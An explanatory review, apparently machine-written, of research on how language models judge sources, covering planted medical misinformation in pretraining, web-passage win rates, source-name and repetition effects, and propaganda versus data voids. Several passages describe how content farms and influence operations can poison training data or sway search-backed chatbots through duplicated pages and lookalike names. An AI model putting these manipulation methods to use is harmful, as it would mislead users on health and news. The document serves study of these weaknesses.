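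In a training run of 100 billion tokens, one token in 100,000 is a million tokens, or roughly 800 articles as long as the supplement shop's. Mendu and colleagues estimate that pages promoting false or harmful beliefs are hundreds of times more common than that in open corpora. But those pages cover many subjects, while the planted text was, by design, concentrated on a few medical topics. The experiment shows how little text can matter when it all concerns the same question, but it doesn't give a general safe limit for pseudoscience.

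Some harmful answers contain nothing false. In Zhou and colleagues' focus groups, an expert on partner violence warned that advice to "set clear boundaries" can provoke an abusive partner into worse abuse. Participants also noted that a list can imply an unintended order of importance.

### Weak sources in the prompt

A chatbot that searches the web has to answer from whatever pages it finds, and these may disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a test from disputed questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected real web passages that argue for "yes" or "no", showed a model one of each, and recorded which side its answer took. A passage's win rate is

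win rate = comparisons in which the answer agrees with the passage / all its comparisons

The researchers showed each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer. The test for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

For four of the five models, but not for GPT-4, the passages that won tended to be the ones closest to the question. Wan and colleagues then tested edits to the passages. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding a first line that stated which question the text was about raised it substantially, although this gave the model no new evidence.

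Content farms such as Demand Media chose their topics from people's searches, so a farm might well have a page titled "Does alkaline water cure arthritis?" A hospital is more likely to have a long guide to arthritis that mentions alkaline water once, so the farm's page would score higher on this measure.

An important limit of the study is that the passages came without web addresses, so it tested whether models use signs of reliability in the text, not whether they use prior information about the site. The models were also instructed to rely only on the text provided, and all five are now old.

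Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did the opposite and varied only the source. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables with contradictory facts about invented people, places and things. Their measure of preference is

preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives answer A 50% when the tables have no sources, and 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, it prefers the agency by 15 points. Across 7,440 pairs, the models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

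Showing the social media user's table twice reversed this order. All the models then favoured it over the agency's, and the average preference moved by 30 points. The second copy came from the same user, so it added no support. When a single table appeared under two users' names instead, the preference moved by only about six points and the models still favoured the agency's table. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

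This sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness because content farms can publish the same article on many sites. AutoBait's sites all carried the same articles, and two copies in a model's search results could outweigh a health agency. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original order of preference. By also fine-tuning one small model, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79% while keeping most of the model's preference for institutions. Search engines could also remove near-copies before passing results to the model.

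This study shows that models respond to the type of source and that the response is fragile. It can't measure calibration, because the sources were invented and a fictional newspaper has no record of being right or wrong.

**Stated and revealed trust.** A model's rating of a source often fails to predict how the model will use it. Wan and colleagues asked models to grade how convincing each passage was, but the grades were poor predictors of the win rates. Schuster and colleagues found closer agreement between stated and revealed trust across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. Asking directly gave the same preference in a stronger form in 139 of them, but the opposite preference in 38. Studies that only ask for ratings, including the large ones on news sites, may therefore be weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when it searches the web.

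Conflicting evidence should also lower a model's confidence in its answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that confidence tended to fall, but not significantly. Only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate. Many models also answer when they should decline. In a version of the invented-facts test that allowed "Can't be answered", most of the 13 models still usually picked a side.

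Models can also make the opposite error and trust a reputable name too much. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave models three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names while leaving the articles unchanged noticeably shifted which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

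Some of this behaviour is sensible. In another of their tests, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. A reader without other information would do much the same. But the models are responding to a name, and Khan and colleagues warn that an operator could exploit this by choosing a name or address that resembles a trusted one.

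A preference for certain sources can also lead models to choose worse items. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that search for products, hotels and research papers on a user's behalf. When the best match came from a source the model disfavoured, and an item that met one fewer requirement came from a favoured source, the model chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. It almost never chose the worse item when the favoured source had the better one.

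Liao and Cao report a similar effect in their screenshots, where the newspaper's name counted for about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article. But they asked whether the *source* was credible, and one bad article in a good newspaper shouldn't change that answer much. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article's claims were true. A paid article about alkaline water in a respected newspaper would be a good test.

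### What these results owe to pretraining

By the time someone tests a chatbot, its developer has fine-tuned it, usually given it written instructions, and often connected it to a search engine. Each of these steps can change how the chatbot treats sources, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the pretraining corpus contained too much junk.

Fine-tuning affects which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two assistants built from the same pretrained Llama model, one given ordinary instruction training and the other trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their preferences among sources differed markedly, even though their pretraining text was the same. Training for search may also affect these preferences. Song and colleagues found that when training rewards a model for choosing better items, the model can learn to use the source as a shortcut.

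Instructions can change the ratings too, without any training. When Yang and Menczer told the models to answer as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets over left-leaning ones, relative to the experts' ratings. Leaked prompts suggest that some companies tell their chatbots to consider sources' credibility when they search, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

The evidence for pretraining as a cause is mostly indirect. Models from different companies agree strongly, which fits this explanation because they all draw on much the same web. Yang and Menczer suggest that a model learns what other people have written about an outlet and summarises it. If so, a model could rate a famous newspaper well without having learned how often its articles are right. It would have little information about an outlet that nobody has written about, and someone could mislead it by setting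 up fake review sites.

Khan and colleagues checked whether the text of ten pretraining corpora could explain how models rank news outlets. They counted how often each outlet's name occurred together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. This rules out only a very simple explanation, because a page that accuses an outlet of having no journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises its standards.

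The outlet's name changed the score almost five times as much in one image-reading model as in another of the same size. Liao and Cao attribute this difference to the models' pretraining corpora. But the less responsive model, LLaVA-OneVision, is itself built on an earlier Qwen language model, so much of the difference could come from later training.

The experiment by Alber and colleagues is stronger evidence because they changed the pretraining text and compared the results, but it concerned false claims, not trust in sources. The experiments on writing style and on consistent false rules also changed the training text, but in small artificial settings. The two-model experiment suggested for credibility blocklists would be a direct test if researchers also gave both models the same fine-tuning, then compared how the models rate sites and how they answer when those sites' pages are in the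 prompt.

### Planted pages and thinly covered questions

A dispute over propaganda centres on this uncertainty about causes. One view is that influence operations have already changed chatbots' answers by getting their text into training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes a supposed American think tank whose site published more than half a million words in nine days. A researcher cited there says an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontractors. The column argues that once a chatbot takes in such text, the text becomes part of the model's training data and loses its citations.

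A Llama model can recite an RT article, which is good evidence that some propaganda has reached pretraining text. But filters and deduplication remove most crawled pages, and a chatbot that repeats a claim may have found it through a search rather than in its training text.

Critics of the training-data explanation point to data voids, search researchers' term for questions that few reliable pages address. In 2025 Alyukov and colleagues argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly because of such gaps. More generally, Yang and Menczer write that people who look up misinformation are especially likely to get unfamiliar sources, and that a model may amplify those sources if it has to answer from them.

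The two explanations predict different things, so it should be possible to tell them apart:

| Check | If the claim comes from pretraining | If the claim comes from search |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The model still makes the claim | The claim disappears |
| Ask a few days after the pages appear | No effect until the developer trains a newer model | The claim can already appear |
| Publish accurate pages on the question | No effect on the existing model | The answer can improve quickly |

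An audit that tests a chatbot only with search switched on can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the search results. Both may contribute, since a model that learned to treat a site as credible might rely on it more when it appears in a search.

In June 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots treated as fact a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The story was probably too recent to be in the models' pretraining text, which suggests they found it through search. *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard gives trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, had both repeated the claim, so this wasn't a data void. Even a model perfectly calibrated about sources might have believed the story unless it compared these reports with a denial from the airline.

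Pseudoscience is more likely to benefit when good sources are missing from search results. Klonick and DiResta point out that paywalls and crawler restrictions also limit what a chatbot can look up, so a good answer may exist that the search can't reach. Content farms can cheaply fill such gaps. If a search returns only a farm's page, the model has no better source to rank above it. The model should then give the page little weight and say that there is no good evidence.
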